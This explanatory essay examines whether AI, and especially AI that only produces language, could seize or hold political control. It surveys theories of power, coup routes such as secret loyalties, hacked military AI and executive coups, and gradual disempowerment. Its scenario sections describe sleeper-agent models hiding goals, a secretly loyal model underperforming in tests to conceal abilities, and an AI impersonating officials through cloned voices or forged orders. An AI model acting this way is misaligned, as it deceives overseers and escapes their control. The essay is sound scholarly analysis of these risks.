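# Concentration of power through AI, and whether AI that only produces language could seize or hold political control

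## What counts as political control, and what is language-only AI?

Concentration of power through artificial intelligence (AI) happens when a few people, or an AI system, gain much more of the ability to decide what happens in a society, and no one else can check them. Rulers have always depended on other people to do their work, and those people could refuse. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a 2026 call for research, lists employees, soldiers, bureaucrats, judges and intelligence officers among those whose cooperation anyone seeking centralised power used to need. If AI does most of their jobs, society loses much of the protection that came from their power to object.

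AI could help concentrate power by operating machines in the physical world, such as automated armies, or by using language to argue with voters, advise a minister or imitate a commander's voice. Whether AI could win and then keep control of a state through language alone is a narrower question than whether it could do so by any means, and careless definitions can decide the answer in advance. If the definition of control is too loose, it includes a president's speechwriter, while one that is too strict excludes a general who commands troops but never touches a gun.

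### Power and its sources

*Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the oldest disagreement among theorists about what power is. One side treats power as the capacity *to* do something. Thomas Hobbes defined it as a person's present means of getting some future good, and Hannah Arendt as the human ability to act in concert. The other side means power *over* people. The German sociologist Max Weber defined it as the probability that someone can carry out their will "despite resistance", and the political scientist Robert Dahl said that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. A laboratory with a new vaccine has a great deal of power to prevent disease and perhaps no power over anyone. If no other laboratory can make the vaccine, it can start to dictate terms, which gives it power over people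 as well.

The sociologist Michael Mann traced power over people to four kinds of organisation. Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power* illustrates them with examples from European history. Ideological power rests on organisations that deal in meaning, norms and ritual. The Catholic Church, for example, won loyalty and money by answering questions about death, guilt and the purpose of life. Economic power comes from organising how people meet their material needs, and merchants had enough of it to lend kings the money for bigger armies. Military power is organised violence, which disciplined spearmen used to beat mounted nobles in a series of battles between 1302 and 1315. Political power is the regulation of a territory, which a king exercised through his courts, coinage and rules for trade across the border.

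Each kind of power can turn into the others, and Mann treats none as the source of the rest. Language works most directly in the ideological network, so an AI that only produces language would have to convert the influence it gained there into power that armies and ministries would obey.

Mann separates military from political power, which a contributor to Hall and Schroeder's *An Anatomy of Power* calls the most distinctive part of his model. Mann told Adereth, in *An interview with Michael Mann*, that his involvement in the campaign for nuclear disarmament had persuaded him of the separation. One historical reason for it is that the army is usually a separate body from the state's other institutions, even where the state officially commands it. This is why officers can overthrow a government, and why gaining control of the ministries does not bring control of the army.

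Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two kinds of state power. *Despotic* power is the range of actions a ruling elite can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. *Infrastructural* power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann illustrates the difference with the Red Queen, who shouts "off with his head". Past emperors could have such an order carried out at once if the victim was nearby, but subjects out of sight were fairly safe. A modern state has tax records, stored information and paid officials everywhere, so a Red Queen who controlled one would be feared "from Alaska to Florida". Capitalist democracies have weak despotic power and strong infrastructural power, while Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came close to being strong in both. This apparatus allows a ruler's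 spoken order to take effect far away, and whoever replaces the ruler may gain control of it along with the office.

### From influence to political control

Suppose someone wants to shut down a newspaper. A columnist who persuades readers to stop reading it uses *influence*, which changes what people believe, want or do while they remain free to refuse. A judge who orders it closed uses *authority*, a recognised right to give orders, so the bailiffs obey without having to be persuaded each time. A gang that threatens the printers uses *coercion*, which secures compliance by force or a credible threat of it. *Political control*, which is broader than any of these, is the ability to make a state's binding decisions and have them carried out, even against opposition. The judge has part of it, limited to one kind of decision and subject to appeal.

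Weber's phrase about resistance suggests a practical test of whether an actor still gets its way when people object, and whether it still does after they learn who is behind it. A president's opponents pay a tax they object to, knowing who imposed it. The columnist fails the test as soon as readers disagree. A forger who sends out orders in a minister's name can get officials to obey orders they dislike, but only until one of them checks with the minister.

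Exposing a deception helps only if it happens in time and the people who learn the truth can act on it. A forged order could start a war before anyone discovers the forgery. This is one reason to separate *seizing* political control, which means gaining it, from *holding* it, which means keeping it despite rivals, people who refuse to obey, and the discovery of any deception. Deception might be enough to seize control but useless for holding it. Many writers on AI worry about AI-enabled coups, in which advanced AI makes it possible for a small group to seize a state illegitimately. After a successful coup, the group would still have to hold the control it had gained.

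A broader account of control comes from Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, who complain that writers on "loss of control" to AI seldom say what control is. They define it as being able to choose goals that are within reach but would not come about by themselves, and then to achieve them dependably. Nobody controls the sunrise, since it comes anyway, and a lottery winner did not control the draw. Being in control takes four things on their account:

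- the ability to set goals and to reset them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- subordinate parts whose own goals are sufficiently aligned with the main one.

To have political control, a ruler must get news from the provinces, make decisions, and have officials who carry them out, even during strikes and conspiracies, without pursuing too many private aims. An AI that only produces language could make the decisions itself, but it would depend on people to carry them out and to supply much of the news.

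Chin and colleagues' definition of control does not require physical contact. They point out that a political party or a schoolteacher can be in control without the physical interventions that engineering definitions assume. They also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when fabricated evidence overwhelms a court. Their definition is so broad that someone who reliably gets dinner on the table satisfies it. Political control is the narrow case in which the goals are binding decisions for a whole state and other people want something else.

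It also matters whose goals are being pursued. A president may gain power by using AI, or an AI may gain power for itself, perhaps through a *human proxy*, a person who acts in the world on its behalf, knowingly or not. Chin and colleagues would count an AI as setting goals if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, without considering whether it is conscious. The two cases blur in practice, but a conflict between the president's aims and the system's can help distinguish them. The president is in control if the system follows when the president has a change of mind, but control has moved to the system if the president's new orders keep failing to take effect while the system's plans go ahead.

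### How much concentration is extreme

Many writers on AI and power have in mind something more extreme than control of a single state. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions. First, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, which may be economic, political, military or epistemic (control over what people know). Second, that actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the resulting order must become structurally entrenched, meaning that it reinforces itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, defines it more briefly as a small number of people making all of the important decisions about the future.

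The two definitions differ on whether control must last. Hadshar expects extreme concentration to reinforce itself but does not make permanence part of the definition. A clique that decided everything for five years and then fell would therefore meet Hadshar's definition but not Stead and Hobbs's. Longview Philanthropy sides with Stead and Hobbs on this point, since its concern is a small group's "durable control over the lives of everyone else".

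They also differ over breadth. For Hadshar, seizing control of even the most powerful government on earth would not yet be extreme concentration, because no single institution makes all the important decisions today. Stead and Hobbs require that a majority of people be disempowered, and they accept several kinds of power as the means. A company that permanently controlled what most people could learn might meet their definition even if governments still decided about war and taxes, whereas Hadshar would consider it a step toward extreme concentration. Hadshar also limits the term to small groups of humans and treats AI systems that gain power for themselves as a separate issue, while acknowledging that many scenarios would involve some of both.

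Stead and Hobbs's wider list is more useful for a question about language, because epistemic power consists largely of words. Their entrenchment condition, however, is better left out of the definition of political control. Keeping control of a state may take different means from seizing it, and a definition that requires both leaves out cases where an actor seizes control without keeping it.

### Language-only AI

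An AI is *language-only* when every effect it has on the world passes through a person who reads or hears its words and then acts. If its text also acts directly on machines, as code, payments or commands, it is an *AI with tools*. Many deployed systems are already not language-only. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) mentions fraud detectors that freeze bank accounts and moderation tools that remove posts, sometimes without anyone reviewing the individual case. Language-only AI is still worth defining because it isolates what words can do alone.

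AI systems fall on a scale from a plain chatbot to an automated army, and the kind of obstacle that can stop them changes along it.

| What the AI does | Example | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks to people who know it is an AI | Advises a minister on a budget | The listener's judgement |
| Speaks under another identity or in a cloned voice | Telephones a barracks as the general and orders the troops to stay inside | The listener's judgement, if the listener sees through the disguise or distrusts the order |
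| Produces text that works on machines | Runs code that halts a ministry's payroll | Passwords, permissions, other software, people who notice |
| Controls robots and weapons | Surrounds a parliament with drones | Physical opposition, or someone who can switch the machines off |

Only the systems in the first two rows are language-only. An email travels through machines, but if nothing happens until somebody reads it, its effect still comes through language. If a clerk pastes an AI's code into a government computer without understanding any of it, the strict definition counts this as tool use, because the clerk has not judged what the code will do.

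The scale ranks channels, but not always in order of danger. For example, a forged call to the right colonel could do more harm than an AI with full access to a canteen's accounts.

### Four hard cases

A speechwriter chooses words that millions of people will hear but cannot make the president say them. This is influence, and the president can end it by crossing the words out.

The monarch's confidant is harder to classify. Courtiers may know that advice came from the confidant, object to it, and still lose because the monarch's authority stands behind it. The confidant therefore passes both parts of the test against the court but fails against the monarch, who can quickly withdraw that authority. The confidant's control is secure only to the extent that the monarch no longer forms opinions independently. The same doubt would apply to an AI adviser that a head of government consulted on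 every decision.

A chatbot that a billion people consult could have enormous influence without holding political control. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that some AI systems are already actors in society and sources of power in their own right. A system meets their criterion if others must orient their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass it. They distinguish economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power, and the chatbot would plausibly have a great deal of epistemic and narrative power. But their criterion is too broad to identify political control. They apply it to navigation algorithms, which redirect millions of drivers but don't govern them, since a driver who knows a better road can take it. Under the definition that Chin and colleagues offer, a chatbot whose answers pull in no consistent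 direction controls nothing, however much it shapes opinion, because it has no goal to achieve. If its owner tilts the answers towards a candidate, the influence is the owner's. Even if that influence decided the election, the candidate would take office, not the chatbot.

A general who only gives orders still commands physical force. Like a language-only AI, the general acts entirely through people who hear words and then act on them. Soldiers obey because they know whose order it is, recognize that person's rank, and are trained to follow orders. They also know that objecting brings punishment and expect other soldiers to enforce the order on anyone who refuses. If officers accepted an AI's orders in the same way, it could control an army without any tools of its own, because restricting the AI to language doesn't restrict the weapons of the people who listen to it. Such an AI would still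 have to acquire the rank, or something that soldiers treat as rank.

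## How could AI concentrate power in a few hands?

Rulers depend on other people, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen if AI ended that dependence.

In the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run today. The leader of an undertaking that large has to convince many people that it is good, or at least tolerable. A leader with an AI workforce could carry it out without having to persuade so many people.

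How soon AI could do so much work is uncertain. Hadshar cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but a 50% chance of every occupation being automated only by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap is a reason not to rely on either date.

The coup scenarios require AI to beat the best human experts only at the skills that help someone take power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. Only part of an army would have to consist of robots, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other units stayed out of the way.

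### Loyalty and access

The most overt danger is an AI workforce that answers to one leader. Forethought, the research organisation that published the coup report, calls this *singular loyalty*. Soldiers and officials may refuse illegal or unethical orders, but an AI won't unless its developers train it to. That may be hard, because presidents and chief executives have a right to give orders. For example, developers might train a military robot to follow both the law and the commander-in-chief without specifying which takes priority. In a constitutional crisis, when the courts and the president disagree about what is legal, nobody could be sure whom the robot would obey.

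A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve one person or group. The person most likely to create one is the head of a leading AI company. Once AI had replaced most of the company's researchers, the chief executive could order it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would then build it into their successors. An army might eventually buy robots from a supplier whose AI had been disloyal for years before any military inspector saw it. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In April 2025, however, such deception was crude, easy to discover and laborious to produce. Forethought thought at the time that it would be very difficult to slip into a prominent model without colleagues noticing, though automated research would leave fewer colleagues to notice.

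Even if every AI system is loyal to the right people, a few leaders could have exclusive access to the strongest ones. People can keep each other in check when their AI systems are equally good at strategy and hacking. But companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they will probably hold back the most dangerous skills, such as weapons research, for much longer. As safety rules tighten, ordinary staff may lose access too, while a chief executive demands an exemption. A company leader could also have a secretly loyal model underperform in tests to hide its abilities from outsiders.

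Each of these dangers makes the others worse. A president with exclusive access to the best AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient systems into the army. A chief executive could use the best research AI to hide a loyalty from auditors with weaker tools.

### Coups with military AI

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. In the simplest, which exploits a *flawed command structure*, the army deploys robots that all obey one person, who then orders them to seize the capital. Armies understand the importance of command structures, so this would be a strange mistake in peacetime. But they could make it during a war scare, especially if the head of state was already the formal commander of the forces and insisted on direct obedience.

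Military AI systems with *secret loyalties* would appear to follow the chain of command until someone outside it gave them an order, which they would then obey. The army's inspectors might miss the problem if the only company with enough expertise to check the systems had also helped build them.

An attacker could also hack the robots, disabling some and taking control of the rest. Hacking much of an army at once seems implausible, but it would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the equipment and reused the same software, since a single flaw could then give the attacker access to thousands of machines.

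The last route is a *secret build-out* of new forces, which doesn't need robots in the state's army. A company's AI designs the weapons and its automated factories make them, so there are no human workers to blow the whistle. In one scenario, a government tries to break up a very rich AI company. The chief executive has the company's robots manufacture thousands of tiny drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital.

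The build-out depends on the strongest assumptions. Forethought supposes that one project's AI could contribute more thought to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. But somebody would still have to test new weapons and find the materials for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

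Flawed command, secret loyalties and hacking all depend on decisions that armies have yet to make, including whether to deploy robots that could be used in a coup. In 2025 military AI only followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping within the law.

### Executive coups

A leader who already holds office may not need robots to seize unchecked power. Such a seizure is called an *executive coup*, and it often comes after the leader has removed the checks one by one.

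In Forethought's version, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency, citing national security, and keeps the strongest systems for personal use. The leader's party uses them to tailor its messages to voters and wins landslide elections. The leader also uses them to watch the population and choose which opponents to take to court. The leader then secretly orders a cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, blames it on a foreign power and uses it to justify emergency powers. Hardly anyone is in a position to object when the leader finally dissolves the legislature.

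Some less dramatic mechanisms in the same account could work with much weaker AI. Governments often lack the staff to fully use their legal powers. With cheap AI labour, a tax office could examine every opponent of the government in detail and leave its friends alone. Civil servants can also stall, refuse or go to the press when they receive an order they think illegitimate. If a leader replaced an electoral commission's staff with obedient AI, the commission would no longer do its job of checking people in power.

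An executive coup requires less capable technology than a robot coup, because the leader already has recognised authority over the police and the army. Much of the work also consists of producing language, such as campaign messages, legal arguments and orders. The scenario's weakest assumption is that AI could produce landslide election victories by finding the right words. Hadshar also notes that democracies rarely slide all the way to dictatorship, which is somewhat reassuring. Soldiers could attempt a more traditional coup with AI's help, for example by hacking the AI adviser that other officers rely on.

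All of these plots put a human in charge, at least at first. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a post announcing their report, compares them with a takeover by AI itself. In both cases, people develop superhuman AI and it seizes power, either for a small group or for itself. A human-led plot could also become an AI takeover if the plotters relied on an AI that was only pretending to be loyal.

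### How likely is it?

Taking over the world requires much more than taking over one country, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that the best plan for it might start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, meaning that they can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove them. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

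Most of the risk involves a head of government. One of the two largest risks is that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. An autocrat already commands the army and faces few checks at home, so the hard part is catching up, which the autocracy might do by stealing models, sabotaging competitors or spending heavily on its AI industry. The other is that a democratic head of government allies with a leading AI company.

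Routes involving an AI company leader add up to only about 8%. The main obstacle is the company's own government, which is well placed to notice a dangerous build-up of power and strong enough to stop it. This obstacle is smaller when the head of government is the company's partner, which may be why Torges ranks the alliance so high.

Torges set a range for each route by combining gut estimates with a simple mathematical model. The model's inputs are also gut estimates, so it isn't independent evidence. The total is the sum of the ranges' midpoints, and the ranges are wide. The range for the autocracy's route alone is 2% to 10%. Almost every route's estimate also depends on a separate guess that there is about a 70% chance a country could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Lowering that guess to 35% and changing nothing else would reduce the total to a little over half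 of Torges's figure.

If there is only an even chance that both conditions will hold, these routes add 11 or 12 percentage points to the overall risk, and the risk if they don't hold has to be considered separately. The estimate is one informed person's opinion, and there is no record of similar events to check it against. The reasons behind the ranking are easier to test than the number. For instance, we can ask whether a government would notice a dangerous company in time, and whether it would still have the power to act.

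### Losing influence without a coup

Torges leaves out futures in which power concentrates without anyone deliberately seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about such futures. The title refers to people losing influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought to run. That need protects people, but is easy to overlook because no one has seen a society without it.

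Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they do useful work themselves. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and workers' pay has stayed near 60% of output for over a century. If AI did the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want. This could happen without any business wanting it, because a firm that insists on human oversight of its decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't.

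Similarly, a creed that ruined its followers used to have trouble surviving, because it depended on followers whose communities lost out to others. AI systems that write and spread ideas among themselves could keep such a creed alive without human believers. Losses in one area could also cause losses in another. For example, companies that profited from automation could spend the money on lobbying for more of it.

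Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable, and even grow richer, while losing influence. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy and other necessities. Their influence might pass to AI systems instead of to a few people, or it might be lost to markets that nobody controls. In the market case, humanity would have lost control without anyone gaining it, which isn't concentration of power in the ordinary sense.

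A ruler would benefit most clearly if AI reduced the state's need for its citizens. Governments have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need pushed governments to become more inclusive. A state that wanted an educated workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

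AI could make governments less accountable by reducing their dependence on citizens' work and taxes, a process some writers call the *intelligence curse*. The name comes from the *resource curse*, the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals instead of taxes to become less accountable to their citizens. Forethought expects a similar effect if a government can raise enormous sums by taxing AI projects. Hadshar points out that even a selfish government today has reasons to look after people, because healthy and contented citizens produce more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. A government with an AI workforce would lose little revenue by neglecting its citizens, and a strike would no longer bring the country to a halt.

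Elections might continue even as power concentrates. An 80,000 Hours interview with Hadshar describes a future in which voters are getting richer and choose whichever candidate offers the nicest handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* observes that capital is distributed much more unequally than labour, so wealth could easily end up with a small group.

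The resource curse is only a tendency. Norway was a democracy before it discovered its large oil fields and has remained one. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if a state no longer needed its people at all.

### Concentration among AI companies

If governments come to rely on revenue from AI, it will matter a great deal who owns it. As of April 2025, according to Forethought, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test for AI. Forethought expects the number of serious competitors to fall. It cites a forecast that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Serving one more customer is cheap by comparison, and industries with such costs tend towards monopoly. The leading company could use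 its income to buy more chips or to lobby for restrictions on its rivals. A government worried about security might then merge the remaining projects into one.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, outlined three possible endgames for superintelligence, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). In one, a single company becomes powerful enough to shut out its rivals and melt their GPUs, the chips that AI runs on.

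Power can also concentrate inside a company. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, the most on record (Herbst, 2026, *Fourteen to One*). At the end of the first day of trading, about 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion, slightly more than the combined wealth of the poorest third of American households (about 45 million).

Owning much of a company's stock doesn't always give someone proportionate control over it. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, so ordinary shareholders don't choose most of the directors. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would spread the money more widely but wouldn't change who elects the board.

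One person can hold most of the votes in a company that develops AI. According to *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap* (Parekh, 2026), Elon Musk holds 84% of the votes in SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI. His supervoting shares carry more votes than ordinary ones.

Whoever holds a majority of shareholder votes in an AI company could dismiss an executive who kept the strongest systems for private use. This isn't political control, because shareholders don't command the police.

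### Reasons to expect power to stay spread out

So far, no company has gained a large lead over the others. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. As of late 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed models. They limit how much the leading companies can keep to themselves, since a company can't recall copies already on other people's computers.

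Progress might also slow down or matter less than expected. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "not much" among the things that might happen after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). In that case, bottlenecks hold back further progress, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. Hadshar adds that more companies might be able to reach the frontier if developers come to rely less on expensive training and more on extra computing power when a model is answering.

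Widely available AI could also strengthen citizens. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) imagines people using AI agents to check whether a politician's claims have any support and match the politician's earlier statements. At present, this takes time and expertise that most voters don't have. Page also describes a darker possibility, resembling George Orwell's *1984*, in which the state watches everyone.

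A close race is less reassuring if AI progresses quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that done by humans. If AI started to improve itself quickly, a three-month lead could become worth as much as a lead of several years is now. Cotra considers the situation extremely precarious even if AI does what its developers intend, because every army would come to depend on AI for protection against everyone else's AI.

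In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues want dozens of companies to reach the frontier of AI. They don't rely on the market for this, and instead propose delaying superintelligence until 2040 and making all AI research public. In an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, they predicted that the race to build superintelligence would end in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

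Competition also protects against some dangers better than others. If a dozen companies were equally capable, any one of them would struggle to build an army in secret and overpower the state. But a president who wanted obedient AI could look for a company willing to supply it. And if all twelve companies replaced their workers with AI, those workers would have no more bargaining power than if a single company had replaced them.

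### What each route needs

In the table, something is "essential" to a route if the route fails without it. Machine access covers training AI systems, running their code and putting them in jobs that people used to do. Physical force covers soldiers, police and robots. The executive coup is the only route in which words are essential and machine access isn't. An AI that only produced language could play a large part in such a coup, but it would be helping someone who already held office.

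| Route | Words | Machine access | Physical force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Useful for getting the design approved | Essential | Essential |
| Secret loyalties in military AI | Useful for deceiving inspectors | Essential | Essential |
| Hacking of military AI | Little use | Essential | Essential |
| Secret build-out | Little use | Essential | Essential |
| Executive coup | Essential | Useful | Essential in reserve, through the existing police and army |
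| Autocracy overtakes the democracies | Little use | Essential | Useful, though faster economic growth might be enough |
| Head of government allied with an AI company | Essential for making the deal | Essential | Comes with the office |
| Intelligence curse | Useful for lobbying and campaigns | Essential | Not needed at first |
| Gradual disempowerment | Useful, mainly through culture | Essential | Not needed |

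## Why do people obey rulers who only speak?

A president who orders an arrest doesn't go along to make it. The president signs a paper, an official passes it on, and two police officers drive to the house. Since most rulers use no force in person, an AI that only produces language might seem able to rule in the same way:

1. Political control consists in the obedience of many people.
2. Rulers obtain that obedience with words.
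3. An AI can produce those words.
4. Therefore, an AI could have political control.

The claims about obedience and words are old, and good philosophers have defended them. When a minister writes "You are dismissed", someone loses a job. A language model can write the same words just as easily, which makes the claim about AI look obvious, but writing them doesn't give the model the minister's power to dismiss anyone.

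### Does control consist in obedience?

Étienne de La Boétie was a French teenager when he wrote the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, in about 1548, about how one man can tyrannise a million others. La Boétie observes that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so the eyes that spy on the people and the hands that beat them must belong to other subjects. In his view, nobody needs to attack the tyrant, who would fall like a statue without its pedestal if people stopped supporting him.

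The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that rulers have only opinion to support them, because the people they govern are always stronger. A sultan of Egypt might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards by their opinion. Even rule by fear depends on opinion, because one man can do little by his own physical strength, so anyone who fears a tyrant must already believe that other people will obey him.

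Arendt (1969) went further in *On violence*, where she defined power as something that belongs to a group and lasts only while the group stays together. A person "in power" is someone others have empowered to act in their name. Weapons are useless to a government once soldiers refuse to use them, and during the Hungarian revolution the weapons themselves changed hands within hours. When a student revolt shook the French state in 1968, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see his generals and won their support with concessions. Arendt remarks that he would not have needed to make the trip if commands had been enough.

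Thomas Hobbes put less weight on opinion than on force. "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words," he wrote in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*. He argued that people naturally favour themselves and want revenge, so they keep to fair rules only when it is safe, which requires a power that frightens everyone else into keeping them too. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. He considered force the means specific to states, though not one they use most of the time.

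Hobbes and Weber are right that a state needs force, but people have to be willing to use it. A shopkeeper who resents a tax pays it because the police might come, and the police come because they accept their orders. Control is therefore still a matter of obedience, as long as some of the people who obey will use force against those who don't.

This makes refusal harder than La Boétie suggested. A farmer who refuses alone will probably lose the farm, and even a large movement can fail if the soldiers keep obeying. In *Violence*, Bernstein quotes Arendt's admission that Gandhi's nonviolent resistance would have ended in massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. People have to refuse together, and the armed ones matter most, which is why coups depend so much on coordination.

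Arendt allowed one exception to the rule that rulers need other people's support, which was that robot soldiers could let one man destroy whomever he pleased. But an AI that only produces language has no robots, so it would need people with guns to obey it.

### What makes an order work?

Rulers obtain obedience with words, but the same words fail when other people use them. The British philosopher J. L. Austin explains why in *How To Do Things with Words*. Some utterances perform an action instead of describing one. A bride who says "I do" at the altar is getting married, not reporting a marriage. Such an utterance can't be true or false, but it can fail. To succeed, it must follow an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, the people and circumstances must be appropriate for that procedure, and the participants must carry it out correctly and completely.

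Austin imagines walking up to a new ship, smashing the bottle against it and announcing that he names it the *Mr. Stalin*. The ship doesn't get that name, because the owners had chosen someone else to name it. Orders can fail in the same way. If one castaway on a desert island tells another to go and pick up wood, the other can reply, "I don't take orders from you," though the same sentence from a captain aboard ship would be a command.

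Eloquence alone doesn't give a speaker authority. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the American philosopher John Searle distinguishes attempts to get someone to do something, which range from begging to commanding, from what he calls *declarations*. A successful declaration makes its own content true, as with "You're fired" or "War is hereby declared". Making one requires both mastery of the language and an institution, such as a state or a church, in which the speaker and the hearer hold the right positions. An orator with no position at a bank can't dismiss one of its clerks. The orator could persuade the manager to do it, but the manager would be free to refuse.

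To be obeyed, a ruler who only speaks needs *standing*, a position that other people recognise as entitling someone to give a particular order or make a particular decision. Someone with standing doesn't have to be persuasive, or even correct. In Searle's example, a baseball umpire's call puts a player out whatever really happened, unless someone overturns it on appeal.

Trying to persuade people can undermine a ruler's authority. Arendt says that authority needs neither coercion nor persuasion, and that a father can lose it by beating his child or by starting to argue with him. An AI that could talk a general into anything, but had to persuade him again each time, would have great influence over him without having authority.

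Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, describes where standing comes from. Suppose a village builds a wall that slowly crumbles to a line of stones. If people still treat the line as a boundary they mustn't cross, it keeps them out as the wall did, but without physically stopping them. Searle's formula is that X counts as Y in context C. The stones count as a boundary, a piece of paper counts as twenty dollars, and a certain person counts as president. When people accept such a status, they also accept rights and duties that give them reasons to act against their own wishes. A clerk who would rather go home may stay late to process an order because it came from a minister.

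*Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* argues that Searle overestimates the role of language in institutions. But even he doesn't think words are enough without force. According to *John Searle on the concept of political power, the power of states* (2011), he, like Weber, considers a government monopoly of soldiers a condition for political institutions. A ministry created by declaration will struggle to govern if a rival has the only army.

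### Could an AI acquire standing?

People obey a ruler's orders because they come from someone entitled to give them. An AI can produce the same sentences, but that doesn't mean it can give the same orders. The argument that an AI could rule by language therefore fails, because "words" means orders when applied to rulers but only sentences when applied to AI. To repair the argument, we would have to show that an AI could also gain the standing to give orders.

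Some philosophers think that AI cannot really give orders or make promises. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes a debate over whether large language models can genuinely perform any speech acts, or perhaps only assertions. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) reports a related argument by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that AI systems shouldn't express feelings, because they have no inner psychology. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also argue that AI systems shouldn't make commitments, because the systems can't follow through after a conversation ends, or make declarations, because the systems lack the authority to change legal or ceremonial facts.

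An AI's lack of feelings matters least for political control. Austin distinguishes acts that misfire and have no effect, such as naming a ship without the right to, from acts that abuse the procedure but still count, such as making a promise without meaning it. Searle goes further and says that declaring war requires no particular state of mind. An AI with no inner life could therefore declare war if a country's institutions gave it that role. It wouldn't need a body either, since a California corporation can own property and sign contracts without being a physical object.

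The main obstacle to rule by an AI that only produces language is its lack of authority, but people can give machines authority. Tennis tournaments already let electronic systems call balls out, and players accept the calls. The organisers gave the systems this authority and can withdraw it. Governments could similarly give an AI an official post.

An AI could also use someone else's authority without permission. People can't recognize a police officer by body alone, so societies use what Searle calls *status indicators*, such as uniforms and passports. A cloned voice, like a stolen uniform, lets an impostor pass as an official. In Austin's terms a forged order is void, but it still has real effects if troops obey it. A willing human proxy is a more dependable source of authority, because a minister who signs whatever an AI drafts gives valid orders. However, the authority still belongs to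 the minister, who can stop signing.

The slowest way to gain obedience is to be useful until people obey out of habit. In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume suggests that the first chieftains gained authority this way. A chieftain stepped in during an emergency, people saw that it helped, and he did it more often until they were used to obeying. La Boétie thought gratitude for such help was dangerous. The people of Syracuse gave Dionysius command of their army during a war, and when he came home he made himself first king and then tyrant. An AI that gave good advice in one crisis after another might begin to gain authority in the same way, although Dionysius also had an army.

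People can rely on an AI's advice without giving it authority. Drivers who follow a navigation app every day, for example, feel no duty to obey it. An AI's advice would become an order only if people came to think that ignoring it was wrong, or at least expected others to punish them for ignoring it. This could happen without a formal decision. Austin notes that people sometimes start a new procedure by "getting away with it", like the footballer who first picked up the ball and ran.

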